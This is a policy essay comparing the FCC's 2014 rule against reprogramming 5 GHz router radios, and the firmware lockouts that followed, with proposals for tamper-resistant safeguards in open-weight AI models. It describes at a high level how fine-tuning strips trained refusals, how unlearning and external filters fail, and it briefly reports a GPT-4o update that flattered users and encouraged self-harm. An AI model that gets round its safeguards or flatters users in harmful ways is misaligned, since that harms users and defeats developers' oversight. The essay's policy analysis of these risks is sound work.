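# Router firmware lockouts as a model for tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight AI models

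## Custom router firmware and open-weight models: the background

A firmware lockout stops the owner of a device from changing the software that runs it. Lockouts on Wi-Fi routers became a public dispute in the United States in the mid-2010s, after the country's radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), required makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to keep third parties from reprogramming a radio to operate outside its approved limits. Some makers responded by blocking all replacement software, which the FCC says its rule did not require. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, have since raised a related problem. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people who download them can remove that behaviour with further training. The router rule is therefore a possible precedent for requiring AI developers to build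 in protections that still work when other people control the model.

The router rule is in the FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014), dated 31 March 2014. Writers often date the rule to 2016, when the deadline for older equipment fell. Leimer (2016), in *U-NII DFS Bin 5 Test Frequencies and Memorandum Opinion & Order*, reminded the bodies that certify radios that after 2 June 2016 nobody could sell, market or import products approved under the old rules.

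The FCC's March 2026 ban on new home router models made outside the US is a separate measure based on national security, as Gingerich (2026) explains in *What the FCC router ban means for FOSS*.

### Firmware and radio parameters

A router is a small computer with a radio attached. Its firmware, the software stored on the device, moves traffic between the home network and the internet, runs the firewall, serves the settings page and controls the radio. The radio code is a small part of the firmware, usually a driver plus some code on the radio chip. Regulators care about this part because it sets the frequencies, transmit power and radar-avoidance behaviour that the device's certification covers.

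People in the US can run a Wi-Fi router without a personal licence, as long as it causes no harmful interference and accepts any interference it receives. The FCC therefore exercises much of its control before the sale. A radio needs the FCC's approval, called equipment authorization, before anyone may import or market it in the US. In *Equipment Authorization and Electronic Labeling for Wireless Devices* (2015), a proposal to revise that system, the FCC observed that manufacturers increasingly use software to set a transmitter's operating parameters, and that some designs may let third parties enable new functions or frequency bands.

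Manufacturers set a router's radio limits in software mostly to save money. Countries allow Wi-Fi on different frequencies and at different power levels, and it is cheaper to build one radio and set its limits in code than to build a different radio for each market. The FCC encouraged this approach. When it opened 300 megahertz of 5 GHz spectrum in 1997 and another 255 in 2003, it aligned the bands with those of other countries so that the same products would work in most of the world. FCC investigators later found that most 5 GHz devices could operate from the 4 GHz bands to almost 6 GHz, a wider range than the Wi-Fi bands.

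Cisco describes how this works in one older family of its radios. The factory locks each unit to the US, Europe or the "Rest of World". On a Rest of World unit, the installer then picks a country code, and the radio applies the channels and power levels listed for that country in an internal table. If a unit locked to the US ends up elsewhere, its owner can send in evidence and get a licence that unlocks the right code on the same hardware.

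Linux, the operating system under much router firmware, has a similar arrangement. The Linux kernel's *Linux wireless regulatory documentation* describes how the system loads a database of national radio rules and looks up the entry for the relevant country. A user can change the country with one short command, though a driver can check the request against data stored in the device and impose stricter limits. A sample entry for Japan flags the channels from 5260 to 5320 MHz for radar avoidance, but not the block just below them. Because the legal limits at this level are database entries, a person who controls the firmware can often change them.

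Some people did something close to that, and their devices interfered with airport weather radar. In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference with Terminal Doppler Weather Radar, which operates between 5.6 and 5.65 GHz. Wi-Fi equipment in that band must have dynamic frequency selection, which detects radar and moves the transmitter to another channel. The FCC traced most of the interference to illegally modified devices that were certified for a neighbouring band and running at high power in elevated places. The specific causes it could establish were usually changes to the software configuration. It attributed no case to certified equipment working as approved.

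Those findings support the claim that modified radios can hurt strangers, but they provide much less evidence about people who tinker with a router at home. The FCC's enforcement advisory concentrated on wireless internet providers with fixed outdoor installations, and the penalty cases it listed were against companies. Changing a configuration also does not always require custom firmware. The FCC's field staff found certain models on which users could turn off the radar function.

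### Why people install custom firmware

Custom firmware is replacement firmware from someone other than the manufacturer. The best-known projects, OpenWrt and DD-WRT, are both more than twenty years old.

People often install custom firmware because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. OpenWrt advertises support for older devices long after their vendors stop supporting them, and Linux Pro Magazine's *Exploring the OpenWrt router OS* adds that many of these devices also gain WPA3, a modern protocol for logging in to Wi-Fi securely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that free router software is frequently more secure than the official software because manufacturers have a bad record of delivering updates. Neither OpenWrt nor EFF is neutral, since OpenWrt is describing its own product and EFF campaigned on this issue, but the point about abandoned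 devices is hard to dispute.

Other people want functions that their router lacks. OpenWrt offers thousands of add-on packages, including ones that block ads on every device in the house, create encrypted tunnels so an internet provider can't watch traffic, limit children's time online, and set up mesh networks in which several routers relay for one another. Researchers also used OpenWrt for much of the work on "bufferbloat", the lag that appears when a router lets too much data queue up. Many manufacturers build their official firmware on it.

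Hardly any of this involves transmitting on a forbidden frequency. There is some overlap, because custom firmware also replaces Wi-Fi drivers and lets the owner adjust Wi-Fi settings, and the same access that speeds up a network might be used to overpower the neighbours'. Still, a person can want everything in the last two paragraphs without wanting to operate the router outside its certified limits. The FCC later made the same distinction in a November 2015 post that EFF quoted, in which its engineering chief wrote that the agency's instructions concerned only changes that would take a device out of compliance.

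### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts what comes next. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how far each prediction is from the real continuation, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much else.

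A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights, whereas a company with a closed model keeps them on its own servers and customers send in requests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

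Fine-tuning continues a model's training from the finished weights, on new and usually much less data. People have good reasons to do it, similar to the reasons for custom firmware. Businesses want a model trained for a particular task on data that never leaves their own systems. Researchers want to examine a model's internals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

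Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's safety training, whereas a router keeps its limits in a separate table. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. From here on, tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal workings that weakens its safeguards, whether on purpose or by accident.

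### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to keep a model from giving harmful help, and developers have three main kinds.

*Trained refusals.* After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of it declining dangerous requests. This makes the model less likely to use its dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge, and further training can reverse the change.

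A developer can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. If the model never learned how to culture a pathogen, a user who strips out its refusals gains less. Results so far are mixed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than delete it, and cites work that broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. It adds that a capable model can pick up the missing facts again from the user's prompt, which no change to the weights would prevent.

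A filter outside the model is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything harmful. This can work well on a company's own servers, where customers cannot reach the filter. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable.

So a duty modelled on the router rule would have to rely mostly on refusals and missing knowledge, and on making both tamper-resistant. A safeguard is more tamper-resistant the more effort, data and computing power it takes to remove it from a model one holds. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous. It is difficult to certify that a model meets even this aim. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify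 Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model which never saw the hazardous data must be slow to learn it.

Mistakes in open-weight models are also hard to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, with a version that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company then restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would keep working.

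### The argument from analogy

The case for treating AI developers as the FCC treated router makers needs five premises:

1. Modifying the product can cause harm to people other than its owner.
2. It is possible to single out the harmful modifications from the rest.
3. The maker can block the harmful ones.
4. A regulator can make the maker do so.
5. The cost to other users is acceptable.

If all five premises hold for open-weight models, a regulator has good reason to require tamper-resistant safeguards. If one fails, the router precedent does not carry over unchanged, though a weaker requirement might still be justified. The following sections examine each premise in turn, and some start out stronger than others.

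It seems easiest to grant that modified models can harm others. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. For biological weapons, the evidence so far is only of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the underlying weakness, because fine-tuning also stripped the guardrails from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. That is a fair point about where a rule should apply, but it does not make the modification harmless, and a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can at least watch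 for abuse and cut a customer off.

Harmful changes are much harder to single out in a model than in a radio. An engineer can state a radio's limits in megahertz and milliwatts and measure whether it stays within them. There are no comparable units for harmful help, and some knowledge can be used both to cause harm and to prevent it. In computer security, for example, people have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Accidental tampering adds to the difficulty, because a person with an innocent purpose may produce the same weakened model as someone who weakened it deliberately.

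The FCC let manufacturers choose how to block unauthorized modifications, and several told it that their equipment already had such protections. The methods available to AI developers are less established. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to embed safeguards that stay effective after others have distributed and modified a model, but it describes the existing techniques as early-stage and technically demanding. A requirement to include safeguards would also be harder to enforce for AI models, because a weight file can be downloaded from another country, whereas the FCC could refuse to approve a router before it went on sale.

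How much a lock harms other users depends heavily on how well the maker can separate harmful changes from harmless ones. A precise lock still lets the owner of an old router get security patches and a business fine-tune a model on its own records, while a crude one prevents both, whatever the regulator intended. In the security part of its 2014 order, the FCC discussed cost mainly as an expense to manufacturers and service providers. In 2015, more than a thousand people who used custom firmware filed comments on the agency's next proposal through EFF's website.

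## What the FCC rule required

The requirement is in 47 CFR 15.407(i), one short paragraph of the federal rules for unlicensed 5 GHz equipment. Every such device must contain security features that protect its software against modification by unauthorized parties. Specifically, manufacturers must add security features so that third parties cannot reprogram a device to operate outside the parameters in its certification. The software must stop the user from running the transmitter at frequencies, power levels, modulation types or other radio settings that the FCC did not approve. Manufacturers must also take steps to ensure that an operator cannot switch off dynamic frequency selection, the radar-avoidance function. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of federal regulations, still had the 2014 wording in mid-2026.

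Manufacturers choose the security method. The FCC's examples are a private network that lets only authenticated users download software, electronic signatures in the software, and a code in the hardware that helps check whether new software may load. Manufacturers must describe their method when they apply for equipment authorization. A companion provision, 47 CFR 2.1033(b)(13), requires a "high level operational description". Neither provision requires anyone to try to defeat the lock, so compliance rests largely on the manufacturer's own description of its design.

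Much of the later trouble came from the gap between the broad opening sentence and the narrower provisions under it. Radio code is only a small part of a router's firmware, but a manufacturer that read the opening sentence alone could conclude that it had to lock the rest too. The FCC's 2014 order has the same inconsistency. In the summary, the agency required makers to secure all software on these devices "to prevent its modification", though it gave the purpose as keeping devices within their authorization. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the FCC would have had no reason to list frequencies, power and modulation if it had meant to prohibit every change. But the order's discussion of device security doesn't assure manufacturers that owners may replace the firmware as long as the radio stays within its limits, so a cautious manufacturer had no explicit permission to rely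 on.

A rule for open-weight models could easily copy the opening sentence, but not the list of radio settings that makes the narrow reading possible.

### The older rule for software-defined radios

The FCC had previously imposed a similar requirement on software-defined radios, whose frequency, power or other operating parameters depend on software that someone can change. In *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios*, published in the Federal Register in 2005, the agency required security features against unauthorized changes in any radio if the manufacturer designed its controlling software to be modified by others or expected that it would be. It also dropped a rule requiring manufacturers to hand over their radio source code on request.

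A company that did not expect outsiders to modify its radio software could certify the product as an ordinary device instead of a software-defined radio. Ruckus Wireless, a maker of Wi-Fi equipment, told the FCC during the 5 GHz proceeding that devices outside the software-defined category might lack that category's safeguards. The 2014 rule made the category matter less because it applied to all 5 GHz devices, whether or not their makers expected outsiders to modify the software.

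In April 2007, the FCC answered Cisco's request to clarify the 2005 rules and took a position on open-source software. The Software Freedom Law Center's *FCC Rules on FOSS and Software-Defined Radio* (2007) is a close reading of that position by lawyers who work for free-software projects. The FCC accepted that manufacturers were already using Linux and other open-source code in wireless products, and saw advantages in it. It was wary of open-source code in the security measures that protect the radio software from modification. A manufacturer that built those measures wholly from open-source elements would face a "high burden" in showing that the device was secure enough, because published details might help people defeat them.

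The Law Center thought this was poor security engineering. Anyone who buys a router can attack it as often as they like and share what they learn, and the Center argued that under those conditions public designs end up stronger because other engineers find the flaws too. It also stressed that the FCC's restriction was narrow, with a high but not insurmountable burden that applied only to security elements and only to manufacturers seeking certification. The rules didn't cover people who wrote and distributed firmware without selling radios, and the Center believed the FCC had no jurisdiction over them. The Center had an interest in that conclusion, but the certification rules do concern hardware that somebody markets or imports.

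The FCC was uneasy about publishing the design of a lock, whereas an AI developer that publishes weights hands over the safeguard itself.

### The weather radar and who interfered with it

Terminal Doppler Weather Radar warns airports of wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction that can bring down an aircraft as it lands or takes off. The system covered 45 US airports when *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) described it. *Case Study* cites a count of at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986 in which wind shear was a factor, with more than 600 deaths. Those accidents happened before the radar entered service in 1993 and had nothing to do with Wi-Fi, but they explain why the government treated interference with the radar as a safety matter.

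Carroll and colleagues worked for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of radio. In March 2009 its engineers spent twelve days at the radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where interference blacked out strips of the display in ten directions and hid the weather there from forecasters. The engineers disconnected parts of the receiver, measured the unwanted signal at several stages, and traced it to 5 GHz devices made by different companies. They then worked with an FCC field agent to find the devices on nearby towers and rooftops.

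These devices had radar avoidance, but in some it had failed to detect the radar. In the third part of the study, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2012) report that only a minority of the devices with this function caused interference in San Juan. To learn why, the engineers generated 24 imitation radar signals in a laboratory, using parameters from the aviation authority, and tested devices against these and against a working radar in Oklahoma City. They then designed new certification test signals that resembled the real radar more closely than the existing one did. This suggests that part of the problem lay in the compliance test. Locking the firmware would not fix a device that passes an unrealistic test but misses a real radar.

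By 2014, the FCC had five years of investigations to draw on. It put more weight on unlawful modification, but it also identified a regulatory cause. Until then, manufacturers could certify equipment for the 5.725–5.85 GHz band under either of two rules. One of them did not require radar avoidance and, for some long-range equipment, allowed stray emissions up to 47 decibels stronger, or about 50,000 times the power. Operators bought equipment certified under this looser rule and retuned it into the radar's band. The FCC called this a loophole and closed it by merging the rules. It also revised the radar test. Because the FCC introduced the software requirement alongside these other changes, any later fall in interference would be hard to attribute to that requirement alone.

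The clearest account of who the operators were is in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2016), which addressed how much time makers of home routers should have to meet new emission limits. The FCC wrote that harmful interference typically came from unlawfully modified long-range devices with antennas that concentrate the signal at least thirtyfold (15 dBi and above). Service providers usually run such equipment outdoors to carry traffic between sites. The FCC accepted that a home or office access point could interfere in theory, "however we have not observed this in practice".

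Height is part of the reason. Carroll and colleagues calculated that a transmitter 153 to 305 metres above the ground, as some were in San Juan, can reach the radar's main beam from 25 to 41 kilometres away. They estimated that a Wi-Fi transmitter on the radar's own frequency needs about 94 kilometres of separation at a height of 304 metres, and less than 23 kilometres at 30 metres. Even 23 kilometres is a long way, so home equipment could still cause interference if many people retuned it. But home routers usually operate indoors and at low power, and their owners have little reason to choose that channel.

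The enforcement record is consistent with this. The companies in the FCC's list of cases range from AT&T to small wireless providers such as Utah Broadband and Rapidwave. Nearly all the cases included a finding that the company had operated devices outside their certification. Rhein Tech, an equipment-testing firm, describes a case, also in San Juan, in which the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each against Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR, which had disabled radar avoidance on devices near the radar.

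The known offenders were professional operators, and the FCC found that many had illegally modified their devices, not just misconfigured them. The agency's explanation of the harm doesn't mention any home users running OpenWrt or DD-WRT. The FCC still applied the requirement to every 5 GHz device, because these devices can tune to a wide range of frequencies. Since home users had not caused the harm, that precaution is much easier to defend if the lock is narrow.

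### Stricter options that the FCC rejected

In the 2013 proposal that led to the rule, the FCC asked whether a device should stop working in certain bands if someone modified its firmware. Cisco wanted access points to lose access to the radar bands whenever anyone other than the manufacturer replaced or reconfigured the software, and said this would be neither difficult nor costly to build. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members use weather radar, also supported disabling modified devices.

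Other manufacturers objected. Ericsson warned that the scheme would require manufacturers to lock or encrypt the entire firmware image and preferred methods that only keep the operating parameters within the permitted range. Motorola Solutions called the extra measure redundant and costly for companies that already followed the rules. Shared Spectrum Company feared that tamper-proof designs would slow the spread of Wi-Fi.

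The FCC sided with the objectors and declined to make manufacturers disable modified devices, which helps show what the rule meant. Under Cisco's proposal, installing custom firmware would have disabled part of the radio even if the firmware respected the limits. But the FCC's reasons were complexity, cost and doubtful benefit. It did not mention the owners of custom firmware, whose interests hardly anyone had raised at that stage. Those who commented on device security in 2013 were mostly manufacturers, network operators, broadcasters and engineering bodies.

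The FCC also decided against making each device broadcast an identifier. Its field staff thought an identifier would help them find sources of interference faster, but the agency preferred to prevent interference and doubted that the benefit justified the expense. It said it would reconsider the idea if interference continued.

The FCC went further than industry wanted by requiring security features on phones, laptops and other clients as well as on "master" devices, meaning access points and other devices that control when their clients transmit. IEEE 802, the committee that writes the Wi-Fi standards, argued that only masters needed the features. It believed that better security on masters in the 5.725–5.85 GHz band would have prevented most of the known interference. The FCC included clients because someone might reprogram one to act as an access point.

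### Deadlines for new and existing devices

The rules took effect on 2 June 2014 (Federal Register, 2014). The FCC required new applications to comply after one year and manufacturers to stop making, importing and selling noncompliant products after two. Motorola Solutions had asked for five years. Cambium, which makes outdoor wireless equipment, said that two years was much shorter than the normal life of an infrastructure product. The agency kept its timetable because it wanted the interference to end quickly, but it later let companies certify equipment for the 5.725–5.85 GHz band under the old rule until March 2016.

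Owners could keep using equipment they already had for as long as it lasted, but they had to leave radar avoidance on, and the FCC could still penalize anyone whose modified device caused interference. Instead of withdrawing older models from the market, manufacturers could update the firmware and amend the existing approval to show that the model now met the new rules. This may help explain why some routers that went on sale before the rule later received updates that blocked custom firmware.

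In the 2016 order, the FCC responded to seven petitioners who had asked it to reconsider parts of the 2014 decision. The main dispute was over out-of-band emissions, the signal that leaks from a transmitter into neighbouring frequencies. Makers of long-range equipment said that the new limits would require heavy and expensive filters. The FCC relaxed the limits for the 5.725–5.85 GHz band and phased them in, with more time for low-gain antennas of the kind that home routers use. The order neither created the lockout nor delayed it, although people sometimes treat it as having done one or the other. The FCC stated that the phasing applied only to the emission limits, and Motorola Solutions, which had sought a longer transition, told the agency that it was not asking to postpone the security features.

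| Requirement | Last date to certify under the old terms | Last date to sell or import |
|---|---|---|
| Software security, most 5 GHz devices | 2 June 2015 | 2 June 2016 |
| Software security, 5.725–5.85 GHz devices certified under the older rule | 2 March 2016 | 2 June 2016 |
| Emission limits only, antenna gain above 10 dBi | 2 March 2017 | 2 March 2018 |
| Emission limits only, antenna gain of 10 dBi or less | 2 March 2018 | 2 March 2020 |

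### The question about DD-WRT

The rule gave manufacturers preparing applications little detail about what kind of security would satisfy the FCC. The commissioners had told the agency's engineering office to publish guidance on which measures work and how much detail to submit, and the office did so in document 594280 D02. The version that caused the dispute, the FCC's *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015), is dated 18 March. U-NII is the agency's name for unlicensed 5 GHz equipment.

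Under this guidance, applicants had to show that a device runs only "properly authenticated software" and that nobody can easily modify it to operate outside its authorized radio parameters. The authentication requirement affects more than the radio, because a router that accepts only software its maker has approved will refuse OpenWrt even if OpenWrt leaves every radio setting alone. The condition about radio parameters is weaker than the rule, which requires that third parties be "not able to" reprogram the device, not just that they be unable to do so "easily". The FCC used "easily" again when it described the duty in 2016. In practice, the agency seems to have wanted modification to be difficult without insisting that it be impossible.

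The rest of the guidance is a questionnaire. Applicants had to explain where updates come from, how the device checks their source, and which radio parameters software can alter. They also had to say what an installer or an ordinary user could change through the settings page, whether the factory fixed the country code, and which settings the device returns to after a restart. Under "Third-Party Access Control", the FCC asked what prevents third parties from loading non-US versions of the firmware. It then told applicants to describe how the device resists "flashing" (writing new firmware into its memory) and "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT".

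Industry had suggested much of this. Cisco, the Wi-Fi Alliance and IEEE 802 had all proposed that the FCC rely on a questionnaire, and one of their sample questions was what stops third parties from loading non-US software. None of the samples printed in the FCC's order mentions DD-WRT or custom firmware in general. A footnote to the guidance gives unauthenticated firmware as an example of weak security because outsiders could then install software "capable of operating the device outside of its authorization". But the question in the guidance, which applicants had to answer, was not limited to such software.

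Users noticed the guidance in the summer of 2015. In September the FCC told Ars Technica (2015) that it had meant to restrict only firmware that would change a device's radio parameters and take it out of compliance, and that no vendor had yet read the guidance as a ban on third-party firmware. Users of open-source firmware were sceptical, because recent updates to some older routers already appeared to block it. In a post published on 8 October and reprinted by Benton as *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, the FCC stated that neither the 5 GHz rules nor a new proposal then open for comment would "require device makers to prevent installation of third party firmware".

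Five weeks later, on 12 November 2015, the FCC's engineering office issued a revised version of the guidance with narrower wording. Julius Knapp, who ran the office, acknowledged the same day in *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates* (Knapp, 2015) that the DD-WRT question had caused "a fair bit of confusion". He denied that the FCC had been mandating the wholesale blocking of open-source firmware. iFixit, a company that campaigns for the right to repair, pointed out that the revised version no longer mentioned DD-WRT.

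The FCC's account of its intentions is believable. It matches the narrower provisions of the rule and the decision not to disable modified devices, and the agency gave the same explanation in September, October and November. But for at least eight months, the FCC had asked manufacturers in its official questionnaire how they kept DD-WRT off their products. A manufacturer could answer that question fully by saying it blocked all unsigned firmware. Answering that owners could install DD-WRT but not use it to change the radio limits was riskier, and building such a router required more engineering.

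The FCC's revised question did not remove the incentive to lock all of a router's firmware. One manufacturer's later filing, also titled *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, uses the revised guidance. Asked how it controls the radio driver, the company replied that the Wi-Fi driver and firmware are part of the system firmware, which is stored in protected flash memory that third parties cannot access. This protects the radio by locking the rest of the system firmware along with it. The FCC had clarified that manufacturers did not have to block custom firmware, but it had not required them to allow it.

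### Attempts at a wider duty

The new proposal that the FCC mentioned in October dated from July 2015. Much of it was administrative. According to a summary by ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators, the FCC wanted to merge two self-approval procedures into one and clarify how it certifies radios whose parameters depend on software. The FCC already required that third-party software be unable to modify certain categories of device in a way that causes harmful interference. In the text that Benton reprinted, it described the larger aim of making this a condition of every device approval.

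This time the users of custom firmware took part. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Co-Signs Response to Proposed FCC Rule Changes Affecting Wireless Devices* (2015) records a joint objection with the prpl Foundation (an open-source industry group) and several others. The Software Freedom Law Center's *SFLC Files Comment with FCC Arguing Against Overbroad Rules Prohibiting User Modification* (2015) argues that the FCC has no authority over device software that neither affects the transmitter nor creates interference. If that is correct, the agency could not have ordered a complete firmware lockout, though a manufacturer could still choose one for its own reasons. Knapp reported thousands of comments about the software provision and conceded that people feared it would lead companies to lock their devices against security fixes as well.

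The general duty does not appear to have become law. In July 2017 the FCC adopted parts of the package, including the merged self-approval procedure and electronic labelling, but not that duty. The agency has continued to require software security for particular kinds of equipment. When it opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi, for example, it required the more powerful access points to consult a database of protected users before transmitting. A separate clause in the eCFR requires those access points to be secure against modifications that would break the band's rules.

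The European Union has a provision that could be stricter than the American one. Article 3(3)(i) of its 2014 Radio Equipment Directive would require radio equipment to accept software only after someone has demonstrated that the equipment and software comply in combination, whereas the FCC rule prohibits a radio from operating outside its limits. A volunteer firmware project that supports hundreds of models would struggle to demonstrate compliance for each one. The provision has no effect, however, until the European Commission names the classes of equipment it covers. The Commission had named none by August 2025, when cybersecurity requirements under other points of the same article began to apply to internet-connected radio equipment.

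## How manufacturers responded and what happened to custom firmware

By June 2016, every maker selling 5 GHz routers in the US had to stop owners from operating the radio outside its certified limits. The simplest way was to block all replacement software. TP-Link, a large maker of home routers, announced that it would do this across its range. Linksys blocked replacement software on all but one product line, and Asus gave conflicting indications of what it would do.

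### How a radio limit became a locked router

Router makers usually put the operating system, the settings page and the radio driver into one firmware file, so someone who installs OpenWrt to block ads replaces the radio driver too. The hardware can also be hard to separate. Many routers use a system-on-a-chip, a single chip that does most of the device's work, and Techdirt's *Despite New FCC Rules, Linksys, Asus Say They'll Still Support Third Party* (2016) explains that the radio on these is not fully distinguishable from the other hardware. A maker that wants to allow the ad blocker and still protect the radio needs a barrier between them, which an existing design may not have.

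Building that barrier costs money. Eric Schultz, a free-software advocate at the prpl Foundation, told Ars Technica readers that few companies would bother because they would have to rewrite drivers, redesign firmware and create new radios, and then hope that the FCC accepted the result. A competitor that locked everything could reach the shops sooner. Kathy Giori, a product manager at the Wi-Fi chip maker Qualcomm Atheros, agreed that "the easiest way to comply is to lock down the whole platform," which was also the easiest answer to write on the FCC's questionnaire.

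Giori thought a partial lock was technically possible, because people can already replace the operating system on an Android phone without altering how its radios behave. But a phone can use GPS to determine which country's limits apply, whereas a router can't detect its location. Giori also worried about businesses that write their own firmware for Wi-Fi hotspots. If routers accept only software with an approved digital key, somebody has to manage keys for all those businesses.

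The manufacturer also carries most of the legal risk. It needs the equipment authorization, and the FCC can fine it for selling a router that breaks the rules. A reader in LWN's *Comments on "TP-Link agrees to allow third-party firmware in FCC settlement"* (2016), a discussion on a Linux news site, thought it was wrong to hold manufacturers responsible for how their products could be modified. The reader argued that drivers are held responsible for speeding, and nobody forces carmakers to build cars that cannot exceed the limit. The comparison has some force, but a speeding car is much easier to spot than a transmitter operating outside the rules, as the engineers in San Juan found.

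Compared with that risk, a maker had few sales to lose by locking its routers. Channel Futures guessed in *Linksys sees value in open source market for WRT wireless routers* that custom firmware users were at most a tiny fraction of Linksys's customers. A full lock would annoy them, but most other buyers would never notice.

The FCC knew that companies might choose this option. A spokesperson told Ars Technica in September 2015 that manufacturers "could choose to ban software mods", although the agency would accept any other method that kept the radio compliant. A senior official added that the FCC believed most devices could lock their radio parameters and still run custom firmware. Even if this was true, the rule gave companies no reason to do the extra work of locking only those parameters.

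### The filing by Dave Täht, Vint Cerf and others

The best-known objection came in autumn 2015, while the FCC was considering extending the software duty to more kinds of radio equipment. Dave Täht, a co-founder of the bufferbloat project, and Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, filed a joint response with more than 260 other people, including Linux creator Linus Torvalds, security expert Bruce Schneier, and former FCC chief technologist David Farber.

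They began by arguing that most home routers shipped with software four or more years out of date, and that makers had little financial reason to improve it because buyers did not pay more for better maintenance. In August 2015, researchers had found critical flaws in a brand-new Belkin model. The FCC's certification process did not catch such problems because it tests the radio. If the manufacturer will not fix a router's firmware, the owner can only install someone else's, and a lockout prevents that.

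The signatories also argued that outsiders need to inspect the code that controls the radio. Volkswagen had just admitted that software in its diesel cars cheated on emissions tests. A router with closed radio code could likewise pass laboratory tests and exceed its limits elsewhere, and nobody outside the company could check.

Two of their examples concerned the radio itself. In one, a faulty driver resent the same data for tens of seconds, which tied up the channel and interfered with other users until volunteers fixed it. In the other, firmware for a Qualcomm chip still did not meet a European standard for checking that a channel is free before transmitting, even after the chip had been on sale for more than two years. The filing said that engineers with licences to the source code could not work together on repairs because of concerns about the FCC's rules. These cases show that locking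 firmware to prevent interference can also stop people from fixing it. However, they involve ordinary Wi-Fi congestion, and the people reporting them wanted the code opened.

Instead of a lock, the signatories proposed that the FCC require each maker to:

- publish the complete, maintained source code for its radio driver and radio firmware;
- ship routers with a secure update system that the owner ultimately controls;
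- fix regulatory violations and known security flaws within 45 days of disclosure, and keep doing so for at least five years after the last sale;
- lose certification for a product if it failed to do these things.

They also asked the FCC to repeal any rules that led companies to ship undocumented radio code or block owners' repairs. They recommended keeping radios within national limits by using the digitally signed database of country rules that Linux already used, and suggested that the FCC review the database regularly.

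This plan was good for keeping routers patched but weaker for protecting the radar. The database helps owners who want to comply, but the signatories accepted that a wilfully negligent owner could still break the limits. The operators the FCC penalized in San Juan had disabled radar avoidance themselves. Publishing the radio code would have made their equipment easier to inspect but would not have stopped them.

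In the filing, the signatories also asked, more modestly, that the FCC say so clearly if it did not mean to prohibit replacement firmware. Knapp did that in his post of 12 November 2015, after FCC staff had spoken directly with some of the people affected.

The FCC did much less about the plan for published code and compulsory updates. Täht, who later met senior FCC staff, concluded in the LWN discussion that many of the recommendations were outside the FCC's mandate and would need the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. He had come to see the FCC as a harried organization whose first solution to complaints about weather radar was too broad.

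### Which makers blocked custom firmware

Knapp's statement did not stop the lockouts. In March 2016, TP-Link confirmed that it was locking the firmware in all its Wi-Fi routers, iFixit reported. The policy covered equipment built after June 2016. Techdirt noted that the company blamed the FCC while saying it respected hobbyists' creativity.

Linksys instead kept its WRT routers open to custom firmware. Developers first wrote OpenWrt and DD-WRT for the Linksys WRT54G, and both projects take their "WRT" from its name. In May 2016, the company announced that new WRT models would store the radio parameters in a separate part of memory, where replacement firmware could not change them. Owners could still install OpenWrt, and product manager Vince La Duca said they wanted it for uses such as private browsing, encrypted connections and faster gaming.

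This was the kind of lock the FCC said it wanted, and Linksys had committed to it before the June deadline. But Linksys said the WRT hardware made the separation possible, so the method might not have worked on other routers without a redesign. The company also kept the details secret because it saw the method as an advantage over competitors. It offered the feature only on the line whose buyers would pay for it, and according to Channel Futures, other Linksys routers would not support custom firmware at all.

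Asus is harder to classify. Its representatives told customers that the company would welcome third-party firmware and was working with the developers of DD-WRT and Merlin, a modified version of Asus's own firmware, to keep their software within the regulations. Yet a reader of the same Techdirt article quoted an Asus update notice saying that the new version was incompatible with "uncertified third party firmware" and with all earlier Asus releases. Both statements could be true if Asus allowed firmware from developers who cooperated with it and blocked the rest. Owners would then have some choice of firmware, but only among projects Asus approved. The incompatibility with earlier releases also meant that owners who disliked the update could not easily go back.

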